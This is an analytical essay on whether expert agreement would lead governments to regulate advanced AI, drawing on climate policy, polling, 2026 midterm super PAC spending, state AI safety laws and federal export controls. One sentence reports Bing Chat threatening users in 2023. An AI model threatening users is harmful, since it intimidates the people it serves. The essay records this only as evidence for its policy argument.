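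The argument that concern about AI crosses party lines relies mainly on the views of Republican voters. Although Trump opposes new rules, 61% of Republican voters want stricter regulation of AI, about twice the share who want the federal government to do more about climate change. AI also threatens things that Republican voters care about directly. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters said AI was a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration. Republicans who want to restrain AI companies also have prominent politicians on their side, whereas those who wanted to limit emissions had very few after 2010.

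The evidence so far suggests that Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how to respond to AI risk than about whether AI is dangerous. That offers some protection against deadlock, because Republicans who accept the danger can still bargain over the response. This shared concern may not last, since Republicans once worried about global warming as much as Democrats did.

Future polls and votes in Congress could help show whether AI risk is becoming a partisan issue. If Annenberg repeated its question with a sample of the same size, the gap would have to grow from 24 points to about 34 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. If voters are taking cues from politicians, the gap should grow most among people who follow politics closely, as it did on climate. In September, 42% of Republicans told pollsters they weren't sure about Trump's AI policy, and most of them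 would have to come round to it for a partisan split to form. A vote on pre-emption in Congress that split almost entirely along party lines would be a clear sign of division. It would be evidence against division if Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn sided with Democrats again.

Republicans who now tell pollsters that they want stricter AI regulation haven't yet had to support a Democrat's version of it. Their support will face its hardest test if a Democratic president proposes strict rules. Republican support for solar farms fell sharply after Biden made clean energy central to his programme.

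## If AI experts agreed, would governments act?

Governments have begun to regulate advanced AI while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of the rules so far place little burden on developers, and the one that placed a heavy burden on a developer lasted less than three weeks. Whether firmer agreement among experts would lead to stricter and more lasting rules depends partly on how many of the obstacles to climate policy also apply to AI.

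### Which causes of climate delay apply to AI?

In theory, strict AI rules would have concentrated costs too. They would cost a handful of developers and their investors a great deal, while everyone else would gain a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. By Olson's logic, we would expect the developers to organise and the public not to. But AI also harms some small groups directly. People who live near planned data centres worry about the effects on their towns and electricity bills, and many have organised. An essay in Resources, a magazine about energy and environmental policy, cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in data centres. This is a weak check on catastrophic AI risk, though, because a company can train the same model somewhere else.

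Political spending on AI is also less one-sided than it was on climate. Industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies on climate lobbying by about ten to one. By late June 2026, political groups that wanted stronger AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, compared with $22 million by groups that wanted lighter rules (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because one covers lobbying and the other covers election spending. But Anthropic, a leading AI company, has funded the side that wants stronger safeguards, while no leading oil company ever funded climate campaigners on this scale.

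Free riding takes the form of a race with China. A country that cuts CO2 alone still gets part of the benefit. Opponents of American AI rules fear that restraint would bring no benefit at all, because Chinese developers would build the same systems and take the market. Climate economists call a milder version of this problem "leakage", which happens when a carbon price drives factories abroad:

risk removed = reduction at home × (1 − share that reappears abroad)

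If American rules removed 10 units of risk and a fifth of it reappeared in Chinese models, the world would still be 8 units better off. If all of it reappeared, the rules would achieve nothing and the United States would have given up its lead. Most estimates of this kind of leakage from carbon prices are well under half, but nobody has a good estimate for AI.

The argument that regulation would let China get ahead is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety plan hardly slows a developer down, whereas a year's pause would. Some of the danger from American models also falls on Americans, so a rule could be worth having even if China did nothing, as American limits on CFCs would have been. Competition with China can also be a reason for restrictions. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using a new American model on security grounds, although Stratfor's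 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting American models could let Chinese rivals win.

Long time lags should matter less. Most of the harm from a tonne of CO2 comes after the politicians who allowed it have left office, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. The Resources essay says that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies action, an argument the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change in 2014. In its simplest form,

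value of a rule = damage from a catastrophe × fall in its probability

If a catastrophe would cost the United States $30 trillion, roughly a year's output, a rule that made it 0.1 percentage points less likely would be worth $30 billion. But the 0.1 figure is a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such guesses.

A short time lag also gives governments less time to fail and try again. The United States took 34 years to get from James Hansen's testimony to a large federal climate law. New York's legislature passed its main AI safety bill in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027, which is quick for legislation but slow relative to the pace of AI development.

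Easily reversed regulation is already a problem for AI. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and the next president could cancel Trump's own order just as easily. State laws are harder to undo, but Congress could override them. Gaps in the rules can also do permanent damage. The CO2 that companies emit while a limit is suspended stays in the air, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't take them back.

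### How the politics of AI differ

Few companies can build the most advanced AI models, so in this respect AI is more like CFCs than coal. A government can regulate a handful of developers much more easily than millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes, provided the developers run their models on computers they control.

DuPont could sell a different refrigerant, and a utility could replace coal with gas or solar power, but there is no established substitute for more capable general-purpose AI. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, do some of the same work without most of the risk, but they aren't what the leading companies are competing to build. The lack of a substitute matters a great deal for any limit on how capable AI may become, though little for rules on testing and reporting.

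Many AI experts work for or take money from the companies that governments would regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. It also cites research finding that most computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding from them.

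Exxon employed good climate scientists, but independent researchers could measure the temperature themselves. Outsiders can't study an AI model that a company keeps private, and they learn little about a released one unless its developer explains its failures. When Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Oil executives cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had projected, whereas leading AI companies and many of their employees publicly warn about the dangers of AI. These warnings carry weight because they go against the speakers' financial interests, though a company may also want people to think its product is immensely powerful.

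The warnings make it much less necessary to prove that the danger is credible, but companies that accept the danger still compete. *Resources* points out that without federal rules no company has an incentive to slow down alone, and says AI companies have pushed for years for the government to step in. The companies disagree about how it should do so. *The Next Web* (2026) reports that many of the industry's biggest political donors want a single national framework to replace state laws. If that framework is weak, developers could have fewer obligations than they have now.

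### What did $79 million buy in the 2026 midterms?

A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that these networks and other AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

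About a third of the money went into one primary, for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million for him. In June, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI regulation.

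Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but it still got a congressman who wants to regulate AI. It may also have wanted to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a warning to legislators about what will happen to them if they push for regulation without the industry's input. The race is poor evidence that money beat Bores, because his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, had put $10 million into supporting Lasher.

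After the primaries the networks became cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

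Win rates are a bad guide to the influence of this money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that cryptocurrency groups, whose methods the AI networks copied, give small sums to candidates who are certain to win and then claim credit. The main crypto network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White found that most of the combined AI and crypto money spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. She thinks these losses weaken the groups, because much of their power over Congress came from legislators' fear of them.

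The election results are weak evidence that public opinion beat the industry's money, because they look more like a national swing than a vote on AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those on the pro-safety side. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But in a pre-election survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, even though it had risen faster than any other. The ballot measures are better evidence of opinion about AI because people voted directly on the issue, though only on data centres.

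The election results are also weak evidence about lobbying, which did more harm to climate policy than election spending did. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the new Congress will write any AI bill in committees that get much less attention than an election. Trump can also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### What made governments act?

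Six government decisions show what has moved officials so far.

| Decision | Main provisions | Likeliest causes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Safety plans, audits and liability for developers of the costliest models | Divided experts, industry opposition |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | Expert agreement on transparency, lower cost to developers |
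| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | California's example, public worry |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Other states' bills, public worry |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Classified tests of hacking ability, voluntary review before release | Security fears |
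| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Foreigners barred from using them; Anthropic withdrew both | Security fears, possibly a political feud |

California's SB 1047 is the best evidence that disagreement among experts can stop a bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most cited researchers, supported it, while other leading researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. OpenAI, Google and Meta, all based in California, had opposed the bill too. If Newsom wanted to please them, the scientific argument could have been a convenient reason to give, so we can't tell from the veto which reason mattered most.

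Newsom then asked Li and two colleagues for advice. Their working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm but still recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices. It also supported outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, put several of these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill.

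SB 53 is the closest AI has come to a case of experts agreeing and a government then acting, but the experts agreed on a policy, not on the size of the risk. SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's audits and broader liability, and Anthropic endorsed it. Because expert support rose as the cost to companies fell, comparing the two bills can't separate the effects of these changes.

Something similar happened in New York. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. She signed it despite Trump's order, about a week earlier, for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Public worry probably made it easier to sign, but polls can't show that it changed her mind.

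The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The idea predates the alarming news about AI in the spring of 2026, since the California report mentions that Illinois and New York were already considering bills with yearly outside audits in 2025. The news may still have helped the Illinois bill pass.

The federal government acted for different reasons. In the spring Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could threaten the software behind power grids and banks. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Trump's order of 2 June told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. Officials were responding to a specific ability that their own agencies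 could test and that threatened something they were already responsible for protecting. No disaster had happened, and experts hadn't reached any new agreement about catastrophe.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) calls the ban "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew the models, then restored access to Fable 5 around the end of June after the department relaxed the controls, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

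The government cited security, but it had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and some observers suspect it wanted to punish the company. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) points out that within two weeks OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and OpenAI's president was among Trump's supporters. Still, OpenAI only had to delay a wide release, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using.

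The federal approach has critics on the left and right, and several call it licensing without published rules. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only and reports that officials finished it in August but didn't publish it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump governs by broad personal discretion in many areas and extended the habit to AI, and it disputes the popular view that he had turned towards regulating risk.

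Just Security's reading fits the evidence better than the idea that Trump changed his mind about regulating AI, since he was still opposing new rules for it in September. On that reading, the June decisions are also a weak precedent, because a president who can restrict a model without published criteria can also decline to restrict a more dangerous one.

### How much evidence should come first?

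Five days before Newsom's veto, 17 researchers made the case for waiting until the risks are better understood. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law that misunderstands a risk can do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

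They also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible discoveries, such as a model with a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does. Transformer noted the resemblance to "if-then commitments", in which AI companies promise to adopt particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability.

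Casper and colleagues replied that governments can't simply wait for evidence, because the evidence that reaches them is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, such as openly offensive answers, more than those that are hard to measure. Harms without precedent leave no record at all until they happen. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. A short calculation shows how little those launches proved. If each launch had a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of nine safe launches in a row was

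(1 − p)⁹

The chance of nine successes in a row stays above 5% until the chance of disaster on each attempt reaches about 28%. By the usual statistical standard, nine successes therefore couldn't rule out a one-in-four chance of disaster, and engineers would have needed about 300 in a row to rule out a 1% chance. AI developers have released far fewer than 300 leading models, and each differs from the last, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

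The paper's main contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food companies, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute that studies AI safety. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 have since added at least four, though only for the large developers they cover.

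Casper and colleagues also accuse their opponents of hiding a conflict of interest. Five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta, and their article didn't list those ties. Readers should have known about them, but they have no bearing on whether the argument is right. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' demands for more research. The comparison is fair as a warning, because the words can be identical, and Frederick Seitz and Frank Luntz could easily have endorsed "evidence-based" climate policy.

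A better way to tell whether a demand for evidence is sincere or a delaying tactic is to see what the politician does when the evidence arrives. George W. Bush's White House consulted the National Academy of Sciences, but he kept rejecting Kyoto even after the Academy backed the IPCC. Newsom asked for a report on AI and then signed a law based partly on it. His demand looks more sincere than Bush's by this test, although the legislature never sent him the stricter bill again.

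The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency, incident reporting and perhaps a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues complain that the article left it unclear whether governments should require any of this. The California report, written by some of the same researchers, came much closer to an answer. It counted predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as good evidence, along with harms that have already happened.

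They still disagree about how to handle a danger so severe that governments would have to act before anyone had observed it. Process rules, such as reporting requirements, don't settle this, because the information they produce doesn't lead to limits by itself. Some developers fear that reporting requirements will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people that stricter regulation was necessary. The climate record suggests that even persuasive reports may not be enough. Large American power plants have reported their greenhouse gas emissions to the EPA for more than a decade, but existing plants still face no federal limit on those emissions.

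### Would agreement be enough?

The strongest argument that expert agreement would be enough is that many of the other conditions for regulating AI are already in place. Most voters in both parties want stricter regulation, a few companies control the most advanced models, and several of those companies say the danger is real. The industry's election spending didn't stop either party from nominating candidates who want rules. Newsom gave the lack of scientific evidence as a reason for his veto, and he signed a law once a panel of experts had agreed on what it might contain. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can move quickly under similar conditions. If expert disagreement is the main remaining obstacle, removing it could be enough.

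The cost of a policy has predicted what governments do better than expert opinion has. Australia, Canada and the United States dropped climate policies that voters or companies found expensive, even though climate scientists were close to unanimous. American states have passed AI laws that mostly make developers publish documents they were already writing, and the bills that would have done more were vetoed or softened. Halting AI development because experts agreed it had become too dangerous would be much more expensive than any of these policies. It would threaten the value of some of the world's largest companies, and it would require either China's cooperation or a willingness to fall behind. Nothing in the record on AI policy so far shows a government accepting a sacrifice on that scale for long.

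The second argument is stronger for costly measures such as a pause, and the first is stronger for cheap ones such as testing and incident reporting. Experts already nearly agree on the cheap ones, and states have begun to adopt them. A wider consensus could help turn these state laws into a national law, since opponents would find it harder to say that the science was unsettled.

The June export controls complicate this division, because they imposed a large cost on a leading company within days and without any consensus. Governments can evidently act faster on security fears than on scientists' warnings. But the controls ended within three weeks and produced no law. Governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol because its expert panels published evidence that everyone could examine. The new federal test of hacking ability is classified, so most specialists can't see the results or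 form a consensus on them.
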